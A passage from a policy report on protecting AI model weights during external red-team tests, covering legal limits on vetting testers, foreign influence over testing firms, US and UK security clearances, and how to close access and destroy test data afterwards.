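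US law is a further obstacle. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from rejecting citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. It makes an exception when a law, regulation or government contract requires the restriction, but a developer's own security policy does not qualify. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act also forbids discrimination by national origin, so most employers could not lawfully reject applicants for being born in China. Title VII has an exception for jobs that the federal government restricts for national security, but a developer cannot invoke it just because it considers a job sensitive.

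Export law does not generally justify hiring only citizens either. The Justice Department's position is that export rules do not require it. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the department's claim that the company's export-compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizens. Temporary visa holders have less protection against citizenship-based hiring rules, but they can still file complaints of national-origin discrimination.

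These laws are less clear about testers employed by another firm. If a developer demands an all-citizen team and the firm drops a refugee from the job, the refugee may have a claim against the firm and perhaps against the developer. A developer can reduce this legal risk by separating export licensing from decisions about trust. It records each tester's status under export law only after choosing the team, and uses that information only to decide who needs a licence. To decide whom to trust, it asks every tester the same questions about foreign ties, regardless of family background.

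The depth of those questions should depend on the tester's role. Just Security proposes checking most staff only against government lists of restricted people, reviewing substantive contacts for those who use unreleased models, and reserving the closest scrutiny for the few who could move the weights. In the fictional team of twelve, the two researchers would get only the list check. The three testers who know the full route and the two who attack the final stage would get the closest scrutiny, and the other five would get the intermediate review.

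This approach leaves the developer with some painful decisions. If a tester's parents live under a government that wants the weights and is known to threaten relatives, the developer may reasonably keep her away from the full route. It should offer her another role, since she has done nothing wrong. Because the reason for refusing her is a specific danger, the developer would also have to refuse an American-born tester whose husband was in the same position.

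### Foreign power over the firm

A foreign government may find it easier to pressure a firm than to pressure twelve people. The US government calls this danger foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Cohen Seglias' *DoD Proposes Rule Expanding FOCI Review and Mitigation to Unclassified Contracts* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the definition. A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the direct or indirect power, "whether or not exercised", to decide matters affecting the company's management or operations in a way that may create a risk. This power need not come from owning shares.

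A foreign lender or large customer can influence a firm without owning shares in it. Holland & Knight's *Understanding FOCI Mitigation* (2026) gives the example of a company that owes $20 million to a foreign company, which might be able to convert the debt into shares or influence how the borrower operates. A foreign client whose fees cover a third of a small firm's wages can also ask it for favours.

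US companies report these ties on Standard Form 328 (SF 328), mainly when they want a facility clearance. The form has long covered foreign shareholders (usually those with at least 5 percent of any class of shares), foreign directors, foreign power to appoint directors, and debts to foreigners. The May 2025 edition, available as the Economic Development Administration's *SF 328 Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025), also requires a company to disclose whether any one foreign person supplied 5 percent or more of its revenue or net income, and whether foreign persons together supplied 15 percent or more. The company must also report managers who hold posts with foreign persons or advise them, and anything else that could give a foreigner influence.

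These thresholds are low for a small red-team firm. A firm with revenue of $10 million would have to report a $500,000 payment from a British bank for a single test. The developer would then know which client to ask about, although the payment would not make the firm dangerous.

The 2025 edition of Standard Form (SF) 328 made vague answers harder to give. It added a Statement of Full Disclosure of Foreign Affiliations (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, *DCSA Releases Updated Standard Form 328*, 2025) and a supplement for key managers with foreign roles (Squire Patton Boggs, *New, More Comprehensive Standard Form (SF) 328*, 2025). GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026) lists a newer revision, from February 2026. A developer can ask a red-team firm to complete the current form privately. The developer should also ask for the shareholder register, loan agreements and investors'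 contracts, because lying on a privately completed form, as on the Private SF-86, carries little penalty.

When the government finds FOCI at a company that needs a clearance, it can often reduce the danger without forcing the foreign owner to sell. The remedy depends on how much power the owner has:

| Remedy | When the government uses it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign owner holds a minority of shares and cannot appoint a director | The board formally records that the owner will have no access to classified information |
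| Security control agreement | The owner does not control the company but can appoint a director | Independent, cleared American directors join the board and oversee security |
| Special security agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | The owner keeps a voice on the board, but independent directors outnumber its representatives |
| Proxy agreement | The owner effectively controls the company, and the government wants it kept further away | Cleared American citizens exercise the owner's votes, and the owner keeps the profits and a say in a few decisions, such as a sale |

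In Holland & Knight's *Everyone Come To Play* (2026), the same lawyer compares these arrangements to a bubble around the American company and notes that even a wholly French-owned company can obtain a clearance. Supporting plans set details such as who may visit, where offices may be, and how staff communicate with the parent company. A private developer can copy much of this in a contract, but it lacks a government's authority to inspect the testing firm, and its strongest penalty is to stop hiring that firm.

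These reviews have traditionally applied only to companies that handle classified information. On 7 May 2026, the Defense Department proposed extending them to unclassified defence contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2026), a company would disclose its owners before bidding and have 90 days to put any required remedy in place. Ordinary commercial services would be exempt unless a designated official found a national security risk. The department estimated that the rule could affect about 37,700 companies, more than half of them small.

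Lawyers and trade groups objected that the proposal could delay purchases and that the commercial exemption was unclear, according to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*. The comment period closed on 6 July. The rule was still not final in early November, according to *Unclassified Defense Contractors* (2026), a guide by the law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings.

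Even a final rule would not cover a private AI developer that hires a private red team. It could help indirectly, because a firm with large defence contracts would have documented its ownership and might already have accepted a remedy for foreign influence. The developer should ask which contract the government reviewed, because officials would assess the risk to that work. They might tolerate a foreign investor in a firm that tests payroll software but not in one that tests whether model weights can be stolen.

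### A fictional firm with a foreign investor

Suppose the red-team firm that supplies the fictional twelve has 40 employees. Its two founders, both American, own most of the shares. A venture fund in Luxembourg owns 14 percent and sends an observer to board meetings, and a six-person company overseas builds fake login pages and runs servers for the firm's tests. None of this is unusual for a small technology company. The developer sends the firm a list of questions and reads the relevant contracts.

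| Tie | Questions | Findings | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority investor | Who provides the fund's money? What can it veto? Has it also lent to the firm? | A foreign state's wealth fund provides 60 percent. The fund can veto the annual budget. It holds a loan that would raise its stake from 14 to 31 percent if converted. | A board resolution and a signed undertaking from the fund to seek no test information. No conversion and no use of the veto over this contract until a year after the final report. |
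| Board observer | What papers does he receive? Who else employs him? Can he speak to staff? | He sees client names and contract values. He also advises an AI company owned by the same state. | He leaves the room when the board discusses the developer, and receives papers without any mention of it. He has no contact with the testers. |
| Overseas subcontractor | What does it receive during a test? Who owns its servers? Who can inspect them? | Stolen passwords from each test pass through its servers, which are in a state-owned data centre. | It does no work on this test. The tool builder makes the login pages, and the developer supplies the servers. |

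The share register alone would have shown the developer a 14 percent holder from a friendly country. The developer can find the wealth fund only by checking who invested in that holder. The loan matters because it could let the fund more than double its holding before the test ends, and the share register shows only who has power today.

The budget veto is the most worrying finding. The fund cannot order the founders to hand over a report, but it could hint that it will veto next year's budget unless they help, which might put 40 people's wages at risk. The veto counts as influence under the government's definition even if the fund never uses it. A board resolution would do little by itself because it binds the board but not the fund, so the developer also wants the fund's signature.

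The observer could easily go unreported because he has no vote and is not a director. If the fund had the right to appoint a director, the closest government remedy would be a security control agreement. For an observer, the firm only needs to keep him out of the relevant discussions consistently. The developer could ask for the attendance list of each meeting, which costs nothing and is difficult to fake for long.

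The subcontractor is the most urgent problem, although none of the government's four remedies fits it because it owns nothing in the firm. When testers remotely control a computer they have broken into, their programs normally report to a server, and whoever runs that server can read what arrives unless the testers have encrypted it separately. A state that owns the data centre might be able to copy passwords sent to the server without bribing anyone. The developer should insist on replacing the subcontractor rather than spend time assessing the character of its six employees.

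After all this, the founders could still ask a tester what he had found, and he might see no reason to refuse his boss. The developer can require that neither founder serves as test lead, deputy or report writer, and have each tester promise the developer directly not to discuss findings with the firm's management. If the testers also work on the developer's machines, the founders will have very little to give the fund.

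If the fund instead owned 60 percent, the government might require a proxy agreement, which takes months to negotiate and makes sense for a company with years of classified work ahead of it. For a three-month test, the developer should hire another firm. It should also hire another firm if the fund refuses to sign the undertaking, since an investor with no interest in the test loses nothing by signing.

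A firm's foreign ties can also change after the contract begins. The Pentagon's proposal would give contractors three business days to report a change that might put them under foreign influence, and the developer could set the same deadline for the testing firm. If the founders agree in week five to sell the fund another 20 percent of the firm, the developer needs to know before the testers reach the dummy weights.

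## Government clearances for people and firms

A private developer can read a tester's bank statements and a firm's loan agreements, but it cannot search FBI or CIA files, as the US government does before granting a security clearance. Many former intelligence operators have held clearances, but a developer cannot easily rely on the government's vetting of them, because governments grant clearances to protect their own secrets, and the weights of a commercial model belong to a company.

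### How a person gets a clearance

A personnel clearance is a government's decision that someone may receive classified information up to a stated level. The US has three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) and requires further approval for some material, such as information about intelligence sources. Officials judge whether the person is loyal, honest and hard to pressure, but not whether they are good at their job.

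People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. According to RAND, an applicant must need classified information for official duties and be sponsored by a US government agency. A contractor's employee needs that information to work on a classified contract. The contractor's facility security officer, who handles its security dealings with the government, starts the paperwork.

She then fills in a long questionnaire, usually the SF-86, which the SL5 Task Force used as the model for its private version. The government has begun to replace the SF-86 with a simpler Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. Agencies collected only a little over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which tracks the reform of federal vetting. A developer still drafting its own form would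 do better to start from the new questionnaire.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, investigates most contractors. It searches criminal, financial and intelligence records, and for a Top Secret clearance its investigators also interview the applicant and people who know her. The investigators can normally consult her former agency's security file too, so they can check nine years at the NSA that a private checker would have to record as unknown.

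An official called an adjudicator weighs the results against the thirteen guidelines in SEAD 4 and decides whether she is eligible. If she is, she must still sign a nondisclosure agreement before she gets access, and she gets access only to what her work requires.

Until recently, the government repeated the investigation every five or ten years, but it now uses continuous vetting instead. This combines automated record checks, information from the person's agency, and further enquiries at set times or after particular events, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). DCSA retired the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. It has enrolled about 984,000 contractor employees in continuous vetting, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and jobs site for people with clearances.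 Officials can now learn of an arrest within days, whereas a developer that rescreens its people every 13 months might learn of it a year late.

But DCSA does not send these alerts to AI developers. If the police arrest a tester for fraud in the second week of a test, DCSA may know about it while the developer still gives her access to its network. The contract can require the firm to report such news to the developer, but the firm may also hear it late. Contractors have complained that DCSA sometimes approaches the employee directly and involves the firm's security officer only later.

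### How long it takes

A new Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes 243 days on average, and a Secret clearance takes 197, according to figures that DCSA gave an industry advisory committee in September 2026. The Top Secret figure consists of 20 days to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication.

ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported shorter times in March, 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret. But the March figures left out the slowest tenth of cases and the September figures include them, so the process may not have slowed. DCSA's investigations for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret ones, averaged 82 days between April and June when it counted every case, and 67 when it counted only the fastest 90 percent.

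The statistics also contain mistakes. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, noticed that the council reported 104 days for Secret clearances in one quarter, then changed the figure to 92 in its next report without mentioning the revision. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found inaccuracies in figures from 2024, some caused by a DCSA calculation error. A developer should plan on eight months for a decision, though it may take only five.

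Eight months is far too long for the fictional team of twelve, whose test lasts three months. It also conflicts with the SL5 Task Force's goal that developers be able to switch to SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. If that protection depended on new Top Secret clearances, a developer would have to apply for them before deciding to switch.

About 80 percent of people whom the government vets can start work on a preliminary decision, before their vetting is complete, though this figure is uncertain because only about half of agencies supplied data. The preliminary decision is based on forms that show no problems, fingerprints and the record checks most likely to find something. A tester with an interim clearance may therefore have passed checks not much deeper than those a private company can run, apart from the search of FBI records.

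The agency that orders the investigation, not the contractor, pays for it, according to *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, a recruitment company's article. The wait is still expensive for the contractor, because a tester on $200,000 a year would earn about $133,000 in 243 days, and a small firm may have no other work for her.

The process can also stop for reasons unrelated to the applicant. During the 2025 government shutdown, an authorised official at the contracting agency had to confirm that each person's new clearance was necessary for work exempt from the shutdown, according to DCSA's *NISP Notification* (2025). DCSA also had limited ability to process company clearances.

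### Formerly cleared, eligible, and cleared with access

Testers use "cleared" on their CVs to describe three different situations. The network tester who left the NSA two years ago could be in any of them.

The NSA ended her access to classified information on her last day, but she kept her eligibility, which another employer with classified work can usually revive within about two years without a full new investigation. If the red-team firm gave her classified work, she is cleared with access. If no employer has revived her eligibility, it is about to lapse. She will then be formerly cleared, and the government will probably have to investigate her again before she can see classified information.

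If a red-teamer was formerly cleared, the government once trusted her but may know nothing about her life since. If she is eligible for access but doesn't have it, her approval still stands, but perhaps no employer has a duty to report worrying behaviour. The Defense Department's count of eligible people without access includes some who have left their jobs but remain in the system. If she has access, an employer must report concerns about her, and she should be under continuous vetting.

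Officials may still have doubts about a red-teamer who has current access. At the September meeting, a security executive from the contractor MANTECH said unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programmes, ExecutiveGov reported. Others stay in trusted jobs while their alerts are open. An alert may turn out to be trivial, but a developer relying on the clearance would not know it existed.

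A cleared employee can normally change employers quickly if the new one also does classified work. Within the Defense Department, accepting someone already vetted takes about two days. If the employee moves to a firm with only commercial clients, that firm has no reason to take over her eligibility and no one to do it. She may honestly keep calling herself cleared for months.

A developer can verify a past clearance more easily than a current one. The NSA requires a clearance for work on its secrets, so if it confirms a former employee's dates of employment, she almost certainly held one. She can also request her own government records under the Privacy Act, though the reply may come too late for a short test. Neither the confirmation nor the records would necessarily show why she left.

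Verifying a tester's eligibility or access requires a search of a government database. Only agencies and cleared contractors can use it, and only for official purposes. A developer with a classified contract may have a security officer with a login, but looking up a tester for a commercial job would probably be misuse. The same limit applies to the testing firm's security officer, who can confirm from his own work that a tester is on a classified contract but should not run searches as a favour to a client.

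The developer must therefore rely on the firm's statements. It can ask the firm to certify in writing each tester's clearance level, whether she currently has access to classified information, who employs her for classified work, and when her access last changed. The firm can do this without naming any classified programme. A firm that lies in the certificate risks its relationship with the government as well as the contract, so the certificate is more reliable than most promises and much more reliable than "active clearance" on a CV.

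### How a firm gets a clearance

A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company may receive classified information. It covers the whole company, not just a building. The rules are in 32 CFR Part 117, the US regulation for contractors that handle classified material.

Only a government agency or an already cleared contractor can sponsor a company for a clearance, and only for a contract that requires classified access. The company must operate under US law and have a record of lawful conduct. It must also resolve any government concerns about foreign ownership, control or influence, if necessary by adopting a measure that limits an owner's power.

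The government then clears the people who run the company, including the most senior manager, the facility security officer and the official in charge of the insider-threat programme. In a small firm, one person may hold several of these posts. The board can formally exclude its other directors from classified information, in which case they need no clearance. A developer should ask which directors the firm excluded, since one of them might still read commercial red-team reports.

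After approval, the company must report adverse information about its cleared employees, train them, and inspect its own security every year. A senior manager certifies the result to the government. DCSA also sends its own reviewers, who concentrate on how the company protects classified information. The company can therefore pass a review while keeping a developer's network plan on a badly protected commercial server.

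A company with a facility clearance needs separate approval to store classified material on its premises. Many cleared firms never ask for this approval because their employees work in government buildings. A red-team firm that has a clearance but not storage approval may have little experience guarding sensitive documents in its own office.

The regulation forbids companies to use a facility clearance for advertising. A firm may still answer if a developer asks about its clearance, including which agency sponsors it. But a firm that puts its clearance at the top of its website either doesn't know the rule or is ignoring it, and either is a concern in a security company.

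### Why commercial weights do not qualify

Suppose a developer asks DCSA to clear the three testers who will know the full route to its weights. DCSA would have no basis to do so, because no classified contract requires the clearances. The developer cannot solve this by paying for the investigation, because a clearance must serve a government need. The testing firm's request would fail for the same reason, even if the firm already had a facility clearance. Part 117 requires contractors to keep clearance requests to the minimum their classified work needs, and specifically forbids building up a reserve of cleared employees.

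The government could remove this obstacle by classifying the weights, but it has limited power to do so. The US order on classification applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. A model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers ordinarily meets none of these conditions. If the government did take control of such a model, the company could hardly keep serving it to the public from ordinary datacentres.

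A developer with a classified contract, such as one to run a model for an intelligence agency, may be able to sponsor a red-team firm for clearance to test the classified system. Those testers could then also work on the commercial weights, since a clearance doesn't prevent this. But the developer must base its request on the classified work. If it exaggerated that work to get its testers vetted, it would be misleading an agency whose trust it wants.

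The practical alternative is to hire a firm whose testers already have clearances for their work with other clients. The developer doesn't have to wait for clearances, and the government is still monitoring the testers. However, such testers are scarce, and an agency may call them back to its own work halfway through the test.

### The British system

Britain has a similar vetting system. Security Check (SC), which CHECK testers must hold, is normally required for regular access to secret material. Developed Vetting (DV) is for regular access to top secret material, and adds a long interview about the applicant's private life, money and relationships. Applicants in Britain also need a sponsor. The vetting authorities usually expect about five years' residence in the UK for SC and ten for DV, so that they have records to search. People who aren't British citizens can hold SC, though some posts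 are open only to citizens.

In Britain, a Facility Security Clearance covers the physical protection of classified information on a company's premises. The UK government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* (2021) describes a separate approval, known as IPSA, for companies whose staff need national security vetting. The IPSA assessment covers how well the company looks after those staff once they have passed vetting, known as aftercare.

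Aftercare includes monitoring, welfare, discipline and the way managers talk about security. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021) sets standards for each, as well as for screening before vetting and for assessing the company's insider risks. It is useful to know whether a red-team firm meets these standards. If a tester falls into debt, for example, someone at the firm needs to notice and be able to help her without making her afraid to speak.

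IPSA supports government work, so an AI developer cannot use it just to protect commercial weights, but it can ask the same questions. It might ask an American firm who would notice if a tester stopped sleeping or began to quarrel with colleagues, and what the person who noticed did the last time this happened. It can also consult the NCSC's list of CHECK firms. Because every registered CHECK tester needs at least SC, registration is one of the few ways an outsider can learn that someone has a current clearance.

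### Four ways to involve the government

The SL5 Task Force's preview of a revised standard sets out two ways to vet people with unescorted access to the weights. The government can investigate and adjudicate them under its existing powers, or the developer can vet them under the Sensitivity Levels, ideally with information from the government.

The government path uses the government's own reinvestigation rules, which now mostly means continuous vetting. On the private path, the developer follows the recheck schedule from the March draft. The preview acknowledges that the government path may need new legal authority. The task force is still developing both paths, so their wording may change.

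A developer can seek government vetting through a classified contract, voluntary help or a new law. It can also support a system in which companies vet their own people under government regulation, as nuclear plants do.

| Route | Cost to the developer | Delay | Foreign staff | Government's hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified contract | Security staff, secure rooms and idle salaries; the agency pays for investigations | About eight months for a new Top Secret clearance, once the contract and facility clearance are in place | Almost entirely excluded from the classified work | Strong: an agency can end the contract or withdraw clearances |
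| Voluntary help with vetting | No published price | Unknown | Could keep their access, or lose it on a secret recommendation | Weak on paper, stronger in practice |
| New legal authority | Depends on the law | Probably years | Depends on the law | Potentially the strongest |
| Regulated private vetting | The checks, the staff to run them, and inspections | Years to set up, then probably weeks for each person | Eligible if the rules follow the nuclear model | Moderate: a regulator inspects, but the company decides on each person |

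A classified contract is the only route to an ordinary clearance today. This route suits a developer that already wants government business. Foreign staff gain almost nothing from it, because only US citizens can hold a clearance. In rare cases the government gives a non-citizen with unusual expertise limited access, but not to top secret material.

The government also gains power over the developer. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy, with exceptions lasting at most a year. It also calls for contract terms or other means to prevent companies from disabling or materially changing an AI system that the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that took a classified contract mainly to get its testers vetted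 might therefore give up some control over its own model.

The government can withdraw clearances for reasons that have little to do with the holder's conduct. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances held by people at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, pending a review, because the company employed Chris Krebs, a former official whom he had attacked over the 2020 election. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance decision, and courts have mostly stayed out of such disputes since. If only cleared people could look after a developer's model weights, an official could stop the developer's work by withdrawing a few clearances.

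NSPM-11 also directs the Defense and Energy Departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared threat intelligence and joint AI red-team exercises. In a joint exercise, government testers who already have clearances might take the most sensitive roles, although the exercises could also be tests of how models behave.

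The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026. In the summer, Just Security still described vetting help as a possibility, and it is unclear whether any developer had received it by December. The memorandum does not require the agencies to announce a partnership, and a company may not want to publicize one. The memorandum also gives companies no enforceable right to help and makes all its provisions subject to available funding. A developer that wants its testers checked should ask the agencies directly and not make its test schedule depend on the answer.

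How the government would help is also unsettled. The NSA might search its files for a name and reply with a single word, or DCSA might run a full investigation. A quick search would suit a three-month test much better. It could reveal that a tester has met a known foreign intelligence officer, which a private check is unlikely to find. But it would miss anything the agencies had not already noticed, so the developer would still need its own checks.

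Foreign testers could benefit most from government help with vetting. Just Security argues that this help would let developers keep foreign employees in sensitive work, because officials would judge each person's contacts and conduct. The memorandum does not mention such employees, however. The agencies may have thin records on someone who grew up abroad, and an official with little information has good reason to refuse. The SL5 Task Force has not settled how to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard either, and lists this among its *Open Questions*.

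Accepting the help is voluntary, but the advice would be difficult to ignore, because a developer that used a tester against an agency's recommendation would have to defend that choice after any leak. The agency would also learn who is about to test the developer, and perhaps which testers will know the most. Its records would be another set of files that a foreign intelligence service could steal.

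Another voluntary arrangement from 2026 suggests some caution. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes an NSA-led group working out how developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The process had no published criteria and no apparent legal basis beyond government pressure. Developers probably judged that refusing would hurt them more than agreeing. Help with vetting could develop in the same way, although checking twelve testers is a much smaller favour than handing over an unreleased model.

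**New legal authority.** Congress could let agencies investigate people who work near commercial model weights, even if they never see classified information. Agencies would then need no pretext to investigate testers, and could put them under continuous vetting. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, proposes a national programme to secure AI systems, with personnel security as one of its five main areas.

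A law could set time limits, give rejected people an appeal and protect foreign staff with clean records. Or it could instead require citizenship or let officials remove anyone without giving a reason. Developers should care more about these terms than about whether the vetting is voluntary. The government already has a backlog of investigations, and without extra money AI testers would face the same eight-month wait.

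**Regulated private vetting.** Operators of American nuclear power plants decide whom to clear under a standard set by the government. Under 10 CFR 73.56, the operator must find a person trustworthy and reliable before letting them into protected areas without an escort. The operator checks the person's identity, employment, credit and reputation, gets their criminal history from the FBI, and has them take a psychological assessment. Afterwards, supervisors and colleagues must report any odd behaviour they notice, and the operator must repeat the record checks at least every five years.

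Under the nuclear rules, contractors can run their own vetting programmes if they meet the requirements, but the plant operator remains responsible and has to audit them. Operators also share results, so someone whom one plant has turned away cannot simply apply to the next. A similar system would suit red teams, because a firm with five AI clients could have each tester vetted once, to a standard that all five accept. But one mistaken rejection would shut a tester out of the whole field. The nuclear rules reduce this risk by entitling her to the reasons and an independent review within the company.

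The nuclear rules do not exclude foreign nationals, but the operator must verify their immigration status. The rules were written to stop sabotage, which requires a person to be physically present. A tester can betray an AI developer from anywhere, even a year later. A version for AI testers would therefore need more questions about foreign ties and finances, and some access to intelligence files, which the nuclear rules do not guarantee.

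A similar arrangement for AI developers would also need a regulator. Nuclear operators can use FBI records because Congress gave them that right, and inspectors can penalise an operator whose checks are careless. AI developers have no such right, and no inspectors review their checks. This is still probably the best arrangement to aim for, because it would give private companies the records they lack without letting an agency choose their staff. For a test next spring, a developer will have to run its own checks, prefer testers who already have access through other work, and ask the government whether it has any information on the three people who will know the full route.

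## Securing test data and access after the work ends

After a red team finishes, a thief could use the testers' accounts, tools and records to repeat the attack. The developer can close the accounts and destroy most of the records within weeks. Because the testers will still remember what they learned, the developer also has to make that knowledge less useful.

### What a test leaves behind

The table ranks what a typical test leaves behind by how useful each item would be to a thief on the last day of the test. The order is a judgement, and it would change if, for example, the copied files included a plan of the store that holds the cryptographic keys.

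| Rank | Item | What a thief could do with it | What makes it useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Implants, the programs and devices that testers planted to keep their access | Get in at once, if he can take over the channel that controls them | Removing them |
| 2 | Captured passwords, keys and login tokens | Log in as an employee | Replacing them |
| 3 | The report and its drafts | Follow the whole route with little skill | Fixing the flaws, which takes months |
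| 4 | Working exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw | Break in the same way, perhaps at other companies too | Fixing the flaw in every copy of the product |
| 5 | Raw logs and screen recordings | Repeat each step, after a lot of sorting | Fixing the flaws |
| 6 | Files copied from the developer | Anything from nothing to a great deal | Sometimes nothing |
| 7 | Notes and chat messages | Fill gaps in the report, and learn which testers are unhappy | Partly, fixing the flaws |
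| 8 | Prompts sent to AI tools | Read fragments of everything above | Depends on the fragment |

A backup is as dangerous as its contents, so backups have no separate rank. They are also the easiest item to forget.

Implants and old passwords are the most dangerous items left after a test, but also the quickest to deal with. Once they are gone, the test report becomes the most valuable thing to steal. The 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that details of a network and its flaws would give an adversary "a blueprint and roadmap".

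The European Central Bank's sample contract requires the firm to report any flaw it finds in a widely used product to the product's maker. An AI developer could also require the firm to delete any exploit for that flaw once the maker's fix works.

The data to secure now include the prompts that testers give to AI tools. A tester may paste a configuration file into a tool and ask how to attack it. The tool's provider, which may be a rival of the developer under test, may then keep the file for weeks. Even a provider that promises to delete prompts may be unable to keep that promise. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a lawsuit brought by *The New York Times*. It is safer for testers to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a machine that the developer owns.

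The contract needs to define test data broadly enough to cover all of this. The European Central Bank defines sensitive information as anything someone could readily use to attack its systems, along with intellectual property, confidential business data and personal data that could cause harm in the wrong hands. This definition is a good model because it depends on how the information could be used, so it covers a chat message as well as a report.

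### Closing the access

The developer first disables the testers' accounts and building passes, to prevent the lingering access that Hurel and colleagues warn about. NIST recommends giving each tester a separate administrator account for the test, which makes it quick to remove their access. If the testers shared an account, the developer can't be sure who still knows the password.

The next step is to remove the red team's implants. If the developer changes its passwords while an implant is still running, the implant may capture the new ones. The passwords that grant the most access are therefore worth changing twice, on the last day of the test and again after the implants are removed.

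The testers' activity log is the best guide to what they planted. According to NIST, such a log should record at least the time, the tester, the testing and target machines, the tool and the command. An engineer uses the log to remove every program, device and file the testers left behind. If the engineer finds an implant that isn't in any log, a tester may have forgotten to record it, or a real intruder may have been in the network during the test. The developer should assume it came from an intruder until a tester can show how it got there.

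Backups that the developer made during the test may contain implants too, and restoring an infected one a year later would put the implant back. The engineer should label those backups so that someone scans them before use.

The developer then replaces every secret the testers saw, whether or not they used it. A new password may not be enough, because a login token (data that keeps a user signed in) can keep working after the password changes. Many companies manage logins with Microsoft's Active Directory, which signs its login tickets with a master key. Administrators have to change that key twice, because after one change the system still accepts tickets signed with the old key.

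The testers return their laptops and passes, including any copies of passes they made during the test. They also need to be asked separately about their phones, because a tester who photographed a lock may not realise that his phone has uploaded the picture to his personal account.

The firm then gives the developer one complete set of the evidence. Each side computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents) of every file, and they compare results. The firm should destroy its copies only after the hashes match, because nobody can recover a log that it wiped too early.

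### Destroying the copies

Deleting a file often leaves its contents on the disk. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the second revision of SP 800-88, describes sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". A developer therefore has to decide which attackers its sanitization must stop.

NIST's draft of that revision, from July 2025, explains three methods:

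- Clearing overwrites or resets the storage that a user can reach, which stops simple attempts at recovery.
- Purging makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, and may leave the device usable.
- Destruction ruins the device as well as the data.

The draft assumes that a state could have such a laboratory, so a developer that fears states should require purging or destruction.

Overwriting is a poor choice for the solid-state drives in modern laptops because old data can remain in storage that the user can't reach. For example, a drive might hold 1,024 gigabytes but make only 900 available. Some people used to overwrite hard drives as many as 39 times, a practice that NIST now advises against because it adds very little protection. A drive's built-in erase command can reach more of the storage, but the developer has to trust that the manufacturer built it properly. For technical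 details, the final revision refers readers to IEEE 2883, NSA specifications, or another standard that the organisation has approved.

Cloud storage is harder to erase because the firm cannot access the physical disks. Cryptographic erasure, or destroying the key to encrypted data, may be the only option. It works only if the firm encrypted everything and can account for every copy of the key, so the developer has to settle both requirements before the test begins. Paper is simpler because the only suitable method is to destroy it.

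### What a destruction certificate proves

After the devices are wiped, the firm signs a certificate that typically lists each device's serial number, the method, the tool, the date and the person who did the work. The certificate is reasonable evidence that someone wiped those devices, and a false one would make it easier to sue the firm.

However, the certificate cannot show that no other copy exists, because it covers only the devices that the firm listed. The firm might have left off a laptop that broke in week four and was sent for repair with its disk inside. The developer can catch some omissions by making its own list of devices at the start. Suppose the fictional firm used four of its own devices: the two researchers' laptops, the tool builder's workstation and a file server. If the certificate lists only three serial numbers, someone has to find the fourth device.

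Some organisations forbid outside testers any access to the data once they have submitted the final report. NIST says that in such cases a qualified person from the client should verify that the data has been wiped. An AI developer should do this every time by sending an engineer to watch. The European Central Bank's sample contract also gives the bank a right to audit the testing firm. An auditor could search the firm's email for the client's code name, which would find stray attachments not listed on any deletion certificate.

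### Keeping some of the records

A developer worried about theft still needs to keep some test records to check its repairs. NIST points out that a retest can confirm a fix only if the testers repeat the original test exactly, so they need the original log. The log also helps settle disputes over whether the testers caused an outage. External auditors and insurers may ask for the report and for evidence that the developer acted on it.

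The strongest reason to keep a log for years is that the developer may need it in a lawsuit. Under US federal and California law, the owner of a trade secret generally has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it. The developer may discover a theft long after the test, and without a log it would struggle to show what a particular tester had seen.

Old records can be obtained through lawsuits as well as theft. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to give an outside security firm's report on a data breach to customers who were suing over the breach. A developer that keeps a report listing many unrepaired flaws may have to explain them in court.

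The established schemes leave most of this choice to the contract. The European Central Bank tells banks to agree with the testing firm on how to destroy sensitive information after the test. It suggests asking how long the firm keeps its logs, but sets no period. CHECK allows erasure or secure storage. A developer that hires a CHECK firm should ask whether the NCSC's right to finished reports would cover the developer's own reports. For tests without a set retention period, NIST recommends specifying one in the test plan.

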